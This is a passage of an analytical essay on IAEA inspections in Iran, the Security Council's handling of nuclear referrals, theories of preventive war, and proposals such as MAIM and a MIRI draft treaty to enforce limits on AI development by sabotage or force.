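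Iran had also been restricting inspectors long before the bombing of Natanz. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and stopped following a rule that requires early notice of new facilities. It had also failed for years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. It is therefore hard to believe that Iran would have been fully open if nobody had attacked it.

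Iran replies that the attackers made inspection impossible. Najafi points out that the Agency stopped first, when it withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons. He invokes two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main international agreement on how treaties work. Article 61 allows a state to suspend a treaty when unforeseen events make it temporarily impossible to carry out, and Article 62 covers a fundamental change in the circumstances on which the treaty was based. He told the Board that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations but was unable to perform them.

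The law suspending cooperation, which Pezeshkian signed in July 2025, makes that claim hard to sustain. Article 61 also sets a demanding standard. An attack can make a visit impossible while it lasts, and may leave some buildings too unstable to enter for longer, but it does not make it impossible to write a report. Iran's decision to open twelve undamaged facilities shows that it could arrange safe inspections between the wars.

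Iran has a stronger argument about how others might use the information. In November it told the IAEA's members there was no "solid guarantee" that inspection findings would not help the United States plan further attacks, since the United States sits on the Board and would learn of them. It cited an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. The fear is reasonable even if inspectors leak nothing, because the report the Board most wants, on where the uranium is and how much survives, would also be the most useful for choosing targets.

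Defenders of the safeguards bargain had warned of this danger. Iran had declared Natanz and Fordow, and inspectors were in both during the week Israel attacked. Other governments can draw a lesson from that even if they don't trust Iran. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes how Iran turned against the Agency after the strikes and accused its Director General of bias.

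The two explanations are compatible. The attacks forced inspectors out and gave Iran a security reason to hide its remaining uranium. Iran then went further than that reason required and treated access it already owed as something to trade for sanctions relief. No one can know how much access Iran would have granted without the strikes, but if force supports inspection, Iran should have granted more after them. It has granted none at the bombed plants, and after the second round of attacks it closed most of the others to inspectors too.

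A defender of threats could argue that the theory was only ever about making a state fear bombing. That version better fits Iran in the winter of 2025 and 2026, and the talks in Geneva. But the United States and Israel had already attacked once, and they attacked again during the talks, so Iran had little reason to think that opening the damaged sites would protect it.

### The delayed referral

While inspectors' access shrank, the IAEA Board kept postponing the next step in its procedure, which was to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. The Board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025 but left the referral for later. It put the referral off again that September and November, and once more in March 2026, days after the second war began.

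In a resolution on 10 June 2026, the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. The Board recalled the previous year's finding of noncompliance and regretted that Iran had not remedied it, but still did not refer the matter. The four sponsors later described this as "remarkable patience", according to the UK government. The delays gave negotiators time, though Iran made no visible effort to answer the original questions about undeclared sites. Because of the delays, the Board had not taken its strongest step when the United States and Israel attacked a second time.

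The Board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025, before the bombing, over old, undeclared sites. The dispute over the bombed sites came later. The Arms Control Association mistakenly dates the finding to June 2026 and presents it as a response to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the strikes. The Agency's report of June 2026 quotes the finding from the 2025 resolution.

The Board voted for referral on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Thirteen other states had joined the four sponsors in proposing the resolution. The June 2025 finding had passed with 19 votes, so support had grown somewhat, although the Board's membership changes from year to year. Grossi's latest report had helped the sponsors' case, because inspectors had not entered any Iranian facility in the three months since the June meeting.

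Najafi called the referral legally flawed, arguing that a noncompliance finding requires credible evidence of a breach and that the Agency had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of nuclear material. But the Board does not have to prove diversion, and its 2025 finding rested partly on the Agency's inability to rule it out. Najafi's complaint that the new resolution ignored the attacks was stronger, and one of the resolution's four sponsors was at war with Iran.

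The Security Council divided over Iran almost at once. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed a US proposal to extend the mandate of the UN's sanctions experts by a year. Eleven members supported it and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to Euronews' *UN Security Council fails to adopt US-backed Iran sanctions resolution* (2026). Russia and China do not accept that the old sanctions came back into force in 2025, so they saw no mandate to extend. Although the vote was about monitoring existing sanctions, it showed that new ones had little chance of passing.

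Bahrain, Denmark, France, Latvia, the United Kingdom and the United States then called a Council meeting on the referral for 27 October. Russia and China tried to block it but could not, because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions. Grossi asked Iran for immediate access and called it "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) reported that Russia rejected the meeting's legality and China criticized American policy. Iran's deputy ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, condemned the Council's silence after the strikes. Reports of the meeting mention no new measure against Iran.

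By October 2026 the Council was in a weaker position than before the bombing began on 13 June 2025. UN sanctions were already back, so the Europeans could no longer threaten to restore them. The enrichment plants were destroyed or badly damaged, and the Agency had lost track of the uranium. Any demand for access also had to address Iran's fear of another attack, and the Council could not offer protection against one without US consent.

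## Whether Security Council inaction leads to strikes

People who defend strikes on nuclear sites often blame the Security Council for them, as Israel's ambassador did on the first day of the June 2025 war. The Council's inaction could lead to strikes even though a veto gives nobody a legal right to attack. A more reliable Council would prevent some strikes if that is the case, but it might change very little if governments strike for other reasons.

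### The order of events

A first check is whether anyone had referred the case to the Council before the bombing.

| Attack | Noncompliance finding | Referral | What the Council did with the referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, June 1981 | 1991, over later secret work | 1991 | It was already disarming Iraq after the Gulf War |
| Syria, September 2007 | June 2011 | June 2011 | Private discussion, no measures |
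| Iran, June 2025 | The day before | Fifteen months after | A meeting in October 2026, no reported measures |
| Iran, February 2026 | Eight months before | Six months after | The same meeting |

None of the attackers was responding to a referral that the Council had ignored. At most, they expected the Council to fail.

The war was in its seventh month when the Board finally referred Iran to the Security Council. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) notes that in the same week the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran hit back at American targets in Jordan.

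Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that what the IAEA Board calls noncompliance stems from the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks can't explain the June 2025 finding, which came before the bombing, but they partly explain why inspectors later lost access.

The Council responded to Iran's 2006 referral with orders and sanctions, and nobody bombed Iran's enrichment plants for the next nineteen years. This is the best evidence that Council action prevents strikes, although the plants were also hard to destroy, which may have deterred an attack. Israel first attacked while those sanctions were suspended, but it attacked again, with the United States, five months after they resumed.

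### Whether an expected veto is enough

Defenders of the claim reply that a government doesn't have to wait for a veto it can foresee. Going to the Council takes time and warns the target, and the threatened state gains nothing in return if Russia or China is sure to block any measure. On this view, a long record of deadlock can cause a strike even when nobody has brought the case to the Council.

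Such pessimism is often reasonable. The Arms Control Association reported that when the Board referred Iran in 2026, Russia and China joined Iran the same day in a statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis".

The reply fits Syria best, where Olmert thought that Rice's plan to involve the Council would only help Assad save the reactor. It fits the other cases less well. Begin's government did not mention the Council when it explained the Osirak raid, and Netanyahu, by his own account, ordered the attack on Iran seven months before the Board's finding. In June 2025 the Europeans could still restore the old UN sanctions without risking a veto. Israel may have thought those sanctions useless because they had not ended Iran's enrichment before, but that objection would apply even if the Council acted promptly.

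The reply that an expected failure counts as a failure is also hard to disprove, because it lets anyone blame the Council for any strike, even one launched without first asking the Council to act. A fair test needs to include cases in which governments could expect equally little from the Council but did not strike.

### Why a threatened state may not trust a deal

Political scientists have a theory of preventive war that gives weak enforcement a central place. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, began with a puzzle. War is costly, so in most disputes there should be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may miss it is that each side bluffs about its strength and resolve. Another is that one side can't make a believable promise to keep the settlement, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Fearon explains preventive war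 in this second way:

1. One state is growing stronger, and both sides know it.
2. Once it is stronger, it will demand more, and its rival will have to give in or fight at worse odds.
3. The rising state would gladly promise to restrain itself later in order to avoid an attack now.
4. Nobody can hold it to that promise when the time comes.
5. If the rival expects to lose a lot of power, compared with what a war would cost, it attacks while it still has the advantage.

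This can happen even if neither side is aggressive or mistaken. In Fearon's model, the weakening state attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept", not because it expects an attack. An Israeli government could accept Haque's point that a nuclear attack would be suicidal for Iran and still worry that Iran would use the bomb as leverage, for example to shield its allies. But governments may overrate such leverage. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, cites an analysis of more than 200 coercive threats between 1918 and 2001 in which nuclear-armed states were no more successful than others at blackmail.

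In Fearon's model, states would have no reason to attack if a third party could guarantee their agreements. The Security Council is the closest thing the world has to such a guarantor. The theory therefore supports a broad version of the claim, in which states strike because nobody, including the Council, can guarantee that a rival will stay within limits. But the lack of an enforcer doesn't explain why one dispute ends in war and another in a bargain, because, as Fearon concedes, it is a constant feature of international politics. The explanation has to come from things that vary, such as the cost of fighting and the size of the shift in power. Powell (2006) traces preventive wars, preemptive attacks and some fights over strategic territory to large, rapid shifts in power, and a first nuclear weapon could produce such a shift.

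Fearon also points out that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. The 2025 American proposal that Iran give up uranium enrichment on its own soil would have worked this way. A country without centrifuges can't quickly break a promise not to build nuclear weapons, so its rivals have less need for the Security Council to enforce that promise reliably.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, put more weight on whether rivals can see a state's military investments. They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from these investments rather than from economic growth. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war is enough to deter it, and peace holds. If the investment might escape notice, a state may be tempted to build a weapon in secret and reveal it when finished. Its rival knows this and may attack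 without conclusive evidence that a weapon exists.

That pattern fits the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and, to some extent, the attack on Syria's secret reactor. It fits Osirak less well, because Israel bombed that reactor even though French technicians and IAEA inspectors had access to it. Israel could answer that their access didn't show what Iraq would do once the French had left. On this theory, good inspection does more to prevent strikes than a quick Council vote, because it reduces both the temptation to cheat and the fear of being cheated. By the same logic, the strikes of June 2025 made another attack more likely, since inspectors lost track of the uranium and Iran's enemies became less certain what Iran had.

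Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Known Unknowns* deals with uncertainty about what a rival is building now, but states are also unsure how far the balance of power will shift in the future. *Peaceful Uncertainty* adds this second kind of uncertainty to a model of war and finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than earlier models predicted.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when expectations of the Council could decide the matter. Suppose a government will strike if

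(1 − q) × p × L × r > C

q is the chance that the Council solves the problem, and p is the chance that the rival gets a bomb if the Council fails. L is the loss the government expects from that bomb, r is the share of the risk that a strike would remove, and C is the loss from the strike itself. The numbers below are invented.

Let p be 0.4 and L be 100, so that the government expects a loss of 40 if the Council does nothing. A strike that removes half the risk (r = 0.5) then reduces the expected loss by 20. If the strike itself causes a loss of 15, the government strikes when it thinks the Council is useless. As its confidence in the Council (q) rises, the expected benefit of a strike falls, because the strike is more likely to be unnecessary. At q = 0.25 the benefit equals the loss from striking, and above that the government does better to wait.

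If the rival has spread its plants out and buried them, so that a strike removes only 30 percent of the risk, the strike is worth at most 12 even when the Council is certain to fail, and the government never attacks. It also never attacks if a strike would remove half the risk (r = 0.5) but it expects retaliation to raise the cost above 20. A very frightened government with an easy target may attack even when the Council is likely to succeed. If it puts the loss at 200 and the cost at only 5, and a strike would remove half the risk, it attacks unless the Council's chance of success is at least 87.5 percent.

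So the Council's reliability determines whether a state strikes only when the strike is neither hopeless nor overwhelmingly attractive. Retaliation affects C, the attacker's reach affects r, and hostility between the states affects L and perhaps p. A change in any of these can outweigh a large change in q.

The formula ignores the fact that a government whose window for striking is not yet closing can wait, learn more and strike later. It also treats r as a known positive number. If Braut-Hegghammer is right about Iraq, a strike can turn a vague ambition into a weapons program, so r could be negative over the long run.

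The terms also affect one another. A threat to strike may raise q by pushing reluctant Council members to agree on sanctions. A strike may lower the Council's chance of solving what remains of the problem, as it did in Iran when inspectors lost access. The formula omits bilateral deals, sabotage and living with a nuclear-armed rival. It also counts harms such as fallout on a neighbor or damage to the inspection system only if the attacker cares about them.

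### What the record of attacks shows

The American political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps have looked for patterns across many cases in two studies. For the first, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they compiled a data set of every case from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Using statistical tests, they found three conditions that made this more likely: earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target, and divergent foreign policy interests. The prospect of retaliation did not deter states, and concern about international condemnation did not seem to affect them either.

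All three conditions concern how threatened a state feels, not the Council. The study was not designed to measure what governments expected of the Council, so it can't rule out that the Council played a role, but a theory based on perceived threat performed well without including the Council.

In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict (2.845, with a standard error of 1.006).

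The finding on retaliation needs more care because Fuhrmann and Kreps grouped attacks with serious consideration of attacks. A government that plans a strike but drops it for fear of war has still considered attacking, so the threat of retaliation could prevent many strikes without reducing the number of cases in the data. In his later survey of the history, Fuhrmann attributes several decisions not to attack to expected negative consequences, though he notes that many such factors were insignificant in the statistical tests. The tests seem better at explaining why governments consider bombing a nuclear program than why they decide against it.

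A forecast about Iran provides an informal test of the theory. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) argued that an attack was less likely than news coverage implied, because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States and its plants were too scattered for a strike to work well. It added that a history of violent conflict was "typically necessary" for an attack. Israel and Iran attacked each other directly in 2024, and Israel struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The forecast was wrong about the outcome, but the strike followed violent conflict between the two countries, which fits the theory.

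The second study, *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), examines whether strikes work, using 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It finds that peacetime attacks delayed the target's program, though only modestly. Attacks during a war between the two states did less, because they often missed or the attackers did not know where the important targets were.

In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a heavy water plant in Norway that the Allies thought essential to Germany's nuclear program, but the attack delayed production by only a few months. During the 1991 Gulf War the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear facilities, but many bombs missed, and some plants survived because American planners did not know about them.

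The favorable evidence on peacetime attacks comes from very few cases. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two such attacks since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, and it is uncertain how much either achieved. Iraq and Syria had also each concentrated their nuclear work at one site, which Iran had not done.

Kreps and Fuhrmann end with the paradox that the attacks which delayed a nuclear program came well before any threat was imminent, when international law gives the attacker the least support. This is a problem for anyone who wants states to try the Security Council first, because doing so gives the target time to add plants and defenses. A state therefore has a reason to strike early no matter how well the Council works.

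### Programs that nobody bombed

In many cases the Council acted weakly or not at all, and no strike followed. North Korea is the closest to a direct test, because its case reached the Council. In the early 1990s IAEA inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear plants, the Agency sought the Council's backing for special inspections, and North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The Council imposed no sanctions during the crisis. South Korea had considered raiding the reactor site at Yongbyon as early as 1991, and by 1994 the United States was considering an attack too, but neither attacked. William Perry, then the US defense secretary, later wrote that officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it".

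In 1994 the United States made a deal with North Korea rather than attack its nuclear program, even though the case met every condition of the claim that inaction leads to strikes: the program was alarming, inspectors had reported a violation, and the Security Council had done little. Under the deal, called the Agreed Framework, North Korea stayed in the NPT, and the United States and its allies promised it reactors for electricity. Fuhrmann attributes the restraint partly to the military losses expected from an attack. The deal broke down, and North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009.

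Pakistan never joined the NPT, so its enrichment plant at Kahuta was largely outside the process by which inspectors refer cases to the Council. India therefore could not expect the Council to help. India had fought several wars with Pakistan, and a general ruled Pakistan for most of the 1980s. Both conditions are associated with a higher likelihood of a strike. According to Fuhrmann, Indira Gandhi sought a joint attack with Israel in 1982 and 1984, and her son Rajiv did so in 1986 and 1987. Indira Gandhi approved a plan but called it off at the last minute. India's own nuclear installations were also at risk, since Pakistani officials considered bombing them in 1984. Fuhrmann thinks a strike on Kahuta might well have led to war.

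The table compares these two cases with the Israeli strikes and with China in the early 1960s, when President John F. Kennedy considered attacking its program.

| Program and possible attacker | Earlier violence | Reach | Expected retaliation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq 1981, Israel | Wars of 1948 and 1973 | One main site | Limited, with Iraq at war with Iran | Strike |
| Syria 2007, Israel | Wars of 1967 and 1973 | One main site | Limited, if Israel kept quiet | Strike |
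| Iran 2025, Israel | Direct attacks in 2024 | Several sites, one too deep for Israel's bombs | Missiles and drones, but weakened air defenses | Strike |
| North Korea 1994, United States | Korean War | Known site at Yongbyon | A large war in Korea | Deal |
| Pakistan 1980s, India | Several wars | One main plant | War, and attacks on India's own plants | Plan dropped |
| China early 1960s, United States | Korean War | Options included saboteurs and tactical nuclear weapons | Military costs that officials thought too high | No attack |

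Every case in the table involved earlier violence, so it may be necessary for a strike but is clearly not sufficient. States did less where there had been no earlier violence. Although some suspected that Algeria wanted a bomb, Israel did not attack its nuclear plants, in part because the two countries had never fought a major war.

Some states lack the military reach to attack. Libya wanted to hit Israel's Dimona reactor after the Osirak raid but could not get help from Iraq or the Soviet Union. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African nuclear plant, but Washington did not take up the request. Reach does not distinguish the cases in the table very well, however, since India could have concentrated on a single plant and Israel attacked Iran despite its many sites.

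Expected retaliation best separates the cases that ended in a strike from those that did not. Israel struck when it thought it could bear the response, while India and the United States held back when they feared a large war. This agrees with *Unfair fights*, which argues that preventive conflict becomes more likely as the initial gap in power widens. Six cases are too few to settle the question, and much of what is known about motives comes from officials' later explanations. Still, the Council could offer little in any of these cases, and only three ended in a strike.

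States have also attacked when the Council was unusually active. After the Gulf War, the Council imposed an intrusive inspection regime on Iraq. In January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in a campaign against its weapons programs. Iraq's failure to meet the Council's demands gave the attackers a reason to use force.

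The Council can also fail by letting attackers go unpunished, as Iran's ambassador complained in June 2025. Some evidence suggests that attackers care about the response. India decided against attacking Kahuta partly because it feared that "the international community would condemn us", and Bush wrote that bombing Syria without warning would have caused "severe blowback". Fuhrmann and Kreps found no such effect in their statistics, but condemnation alone does an attacker little harm. The Council has never imposed sanctions on a state for bombing a nuclear site, so nobody knows whether sanctions would deter future attacks.

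## Proposals to enforce limits on AI by sabotage or force

Since 2023, several writers on AI have proposed that states be ready to sabotage or bomb a rival's data centers, for much the same reasons that governments have given for bombing reactors. They worry about superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some expect its makers to lose control of it, which could kill everyone on Earth. Others fear that the first state to have it could dominate the rest. Companies train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialized chips in large data centers, which an attacker could target. The proposals differ mostly over who would decide that a project is too dangerous to continue.

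### A rogue data center

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, brought the idea of using force to limit AI to a wide audience in Time magazine on 29 March 2023. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, urged governments to shut down all large training runs, cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and track every sale of GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing), with no exemption for governments or militaries. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large GPU cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, the others should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

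Yudkowsky later explained on Twitter that the allied countries should destroy the data center even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them, but that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. He wanted the allies to say so well in advance, because he thought unclear threats had helped to start both world wars. He conceded that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and called an alliance that would strike outsiders "extraordinary". He cited Israel's raid on Osirak as a precedent, writing that without it Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait.

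One commenter at the time, under a forum copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, objected that its proposal went well beyond an enforceable treaty because it meant attacking countries whether or not they had signed. Another thought Israel had been right to bomb Osirak but denied that the raid was a precedent, since it was unlawful and no treaty had authorized it. This commenter added that even at the height of worry about nuclear proliferation, states had never signed a treaty to bomb anyone they suspected of having a reactor.

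The second commenter was right about the law, since the Security Council had unanimously condemned the raid. Yudkowsky's history is also doubtful if Reiter is right that Iraq would probably have had no bomb by 1991 even without the raid. But his argument depended little on either point. He believed that if anyone built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions, everyone would die, and a government that agreed would hardly refrain from a strike because of the UN Charter. Governments that did not share this belief would see only an alliance claiming the right to bomb their computers because of a forecast.

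### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which makes a case for sabotage that does not depend on expecting human extinction from AI. Hendrycks directs the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate.

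That September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered the critics and set out the reasoning again:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent and build new weapons faster than anyone could respond. It might even undermine nuclear deterrence.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use that power peacefully.
3. The likeliest route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human researchers involved. This could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one, or lead to a system that nobody controls.
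4. AI projects are easy to sabotage. The data centers are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, most labs have lax security, and their chips come through fragile supply chains.
5. Powerful states will therefore threaten to sabotage each other's projects, whether or not anyone advises them to.

The second step is Fearon's commitment problem, applied to a larger shift in power than a first nuclear weapon would bring. MAIM is an attempt to make the resulting threats predictable enough to keep the peace.

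The threats form a ladder. A state starts with espionage, to find out what its rival is building. It can then use cyberattacks to disrupt the work, and finally attack data centers physically, as Iranian drones did to Amazon's in the Gulf in March 2026, according to Defense.info. Several measures are meant to keep states from climbing the ladder by mistake:

- States would discuss which kinds of AI work would provoke which response, and keep revising these "redlines".
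- They would put data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.
- They would avoid fortifying their projects in ways that a rival could take for a bid for dominance.
- They would use the threat of sabotage to obtain transparency, including inspections of data centers and checks on where chips are.

Hendrycks and Khoja think states will not hurry to accept verification without a strong reason, and that deterrence would give them one. This is the middle position from the nuclear debate, in which fear of an attack persuades a suspect state to admit inspectors.

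In its simplest form, MAIM requires no treaty. Each state decides for itself when a rival's project has become intolerable, without an agency's finding or an appeal to the Security Council. This makes MAIM closer to the Begin doctrine than to the nuclear standoff it is named after. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge the difference and compare MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Much of what they call preemption is usually called prevention in legal terms, because the rival's system would still be unfinished.

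### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the unilateral and coercive act, and that other states could consider it an act of war. They admit that few people see it that way yet, but expect norms to change as security officials grasp the danger. Training an AI is not an armed attack under any ordinary reading of the UN Charter. Until norms change, a state that bombed a data center on these grounds would be in much the same legal position as Israel when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

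Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would work. A state would lose its program whether it gave in or was attacked for refusing, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack. David Abecassis, a researcher at MIRI, made a similar argument. The argument is slightly too strong, because a state that gives in can keep its data centers for other work instead of losing them to bombing. But that loss may matter little to a state that could gain lasting superiority over every rival.

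Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race, because it would steer that state toward less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. If the state still refused to negotiate, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its intentions. This argument supports sabotage better than it supports deterrence, because by then the threat has failed and the rivals have to decide whether to carry it out.

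The two sides also disagree about timing. Abecassis argued that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections are for months to years, and that states could set an earlier redline if it turned out to be faster. An earlier redline would give states more time, but they would have to act on weaker evidence, as Israel did when it bombed a reactor that had never run.

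Hendrycks and Khoja don't think redlines have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival seems willing to test the threshold. But everyone would notice if the power grid failed, whereas outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether AI systems were merely helping a company's researchers or had replaced them, and a company could move from one to the other gradually.

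The broadest reply from MAIM's proponents is that many of the objections apply to any race for superintelligence. States might attack too early on poor intelligence, or panic at a sudden advance, even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This is partly fair, since governments spied on and sabotaged each other's technology long before the proposal appeared in 2025. But a doctrine that presents sabotage as legitimate self-defense could make governments more willing to try it.

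### A treaty that permits strikes

Abecassis, though critical of MAIM, helped to write the most detailed plan for using force against AI projects. In November 2025 he and three colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary. Scher and colleagues published a shorter conference version in July 2026, which refers readers to the full paper for the treaty text. Under MAIM, states keep competing and threaten whoever goes too far, whereas the draft treaty requires all members to stop, including those that would enforce it, perhaps for decades. Abecassis compares the group to a defensive military coalition of the kind former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

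The treaty would ban AI training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The limit is low by recent standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

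The treaty also restricts research, because better methods would make the limit on operations obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a system that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^22, barely above the level at which monitoring begins.

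Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, which would decide by consensus. The council would appoint the head of the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, monitor how their owners use them and coordinate inspections. Both governments would also keep their own verification programs and receive everything the technical body learned.

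The commentary presents the Executive Council as modeled on the Board of Governors, but both founding members have a veto on the Council, while no state has one on the Board. Any treaty member could request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, which the host country would have to open within 24 hours. But the Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, so inspectors could not make such a visit to an American or Chinese site without that country's consent.

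Article XII deals with what happens when all this fails. It allows "Protective Actions", which the treaty text describes as follows:

| Question | What Article XII provides |
|---|---|
| Who may act? | Any member state, alone, without prior approval |
| Against whom? | Any state or other actor, whether or not it belongs to the treaty |
| On what evidence? | "Credible evidence" that the target is working toward superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or imminently intends to |
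| By what means? | Cyberattacks, seizure of chips, military attacks on AI hardware, or physically disabling particular facilities |
| What should come first? | Measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations" |
| Within what limits? | The action must be a last resort, necessary and proportionate, with no annexation, regime change or other wider aim |
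| What must the attacker disclose? | Its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop |
| When must it stop? | When the coalition certifies that the work has ended, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys the equipment, or when the attacker decides the threat has abated |
| Who reviews it? | The Executive Council |

### How much Article XII leaves to the attacker

An attacker would need credible evidence of an illegal training run, but would not have to prove the run's purpose. Under Article II of the treaty, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence. A run a little over a quarter of the size of DeepSeek-R1's would be enough to trigger this presumption. The presumption lowers the burden of proof, because the treaty defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out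 the destruction of humanity, which would be hard to prove about an unfinished system.

Feinstein and Slaughter also wanted to shift the burden of proof to the suspect. This would avoid the argument about intentions that has surrounded every strike on a nuclear program, though it could make a harmless project a target. A military attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether it was.

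Countries could not escape these rules by staying out. Under Article I, only members could own powerful AI chips or factories that could make them. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they would have to assist, or at least not impede, others who took reasonable measures to do so. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, four times as long as the NPT requires. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and after leaving it would still be subject to Protective Actions. The draft therefore does not allow the "painless withdrawal" that Evans had complained about in the NPT.

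The Security Council has only a small role under Article XII, which lists an appeal to it as the last of four examples of what a state might try before using force. A state could comply by imposing sanctions without going to the Security Council, and in an emergency it could skip every peaceful step. According to the commentary, the Executive Council's recommendations may go to the Security Council and the General Assembly, as serious cases under the Chemical Weapons Convention do, but an attacker would not have to wait for such a referral. In Feinstein and Slaughter's scheme, by contrast, a state could act alone only after trying the Security Council and regional organizations in good faith.

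Scher and colleagues propose that a state accused of a violation be required to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, after which the Executive Council could rule on it. They hope this would be fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before acting, but they concede that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires.

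Review after an attack could be weak for the same reason as inspection. If the Executive Council finds that an attack was unnecessary or disproportionate, it may call for sanctions or order the attacker to give up AI hardware. But the treaty requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions and does not require a member to abstain when its own conduct is under review. On the natural reading, the Executive Council could not rule against the United States or China without that country's consent. An earlier version from September 2025, *Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It, required the Executive Council to report on each attack to a conference of all the members, but the later text dropped that requirement.

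Members also promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action that meets the article's conditions or treat it as aggression. This is one of the most important parts of the proposal, because it could prevent one attack from turning into a war. But the promise would be least reliable from a state whose data center had just been attacked. That state would have to decide whether the attack was necessary and proportionate, and it would probably disagree with the attacker. The promise would not bind states outside the treaty.

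The legal basis for Article XII is also uncertain. The article cites the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter and "longstanding precedent", and says that the speed of the threat may require preemptive action. MIRI describes it as acknowledging a right that states have. If states already have that right, the treaty adds little beyond the limits and the promise not to retaliate. Otherwise, they cannot use a treaty to give themselves the right to bomb a country that never agreed to it, and Article 103 of the Charter gives members' Charter obligations priority over any other treaty.

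The precedents in the commentary do little to settle the matter. Scher and colleagues begin with Chapter VII of the Charter, but that chapter gives powers to the Security Council, not to individual states. They also mention the UN sanctions on Iran and three attacks:

- Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010 and was reportedly the work of the United States and Israel;
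- the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025;
- the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998.

The Council imposed the sanctions but did not specifically authorize any of the attacks. The attacks show that powerful states sometimes use force against weapons programs, which is undisputed.

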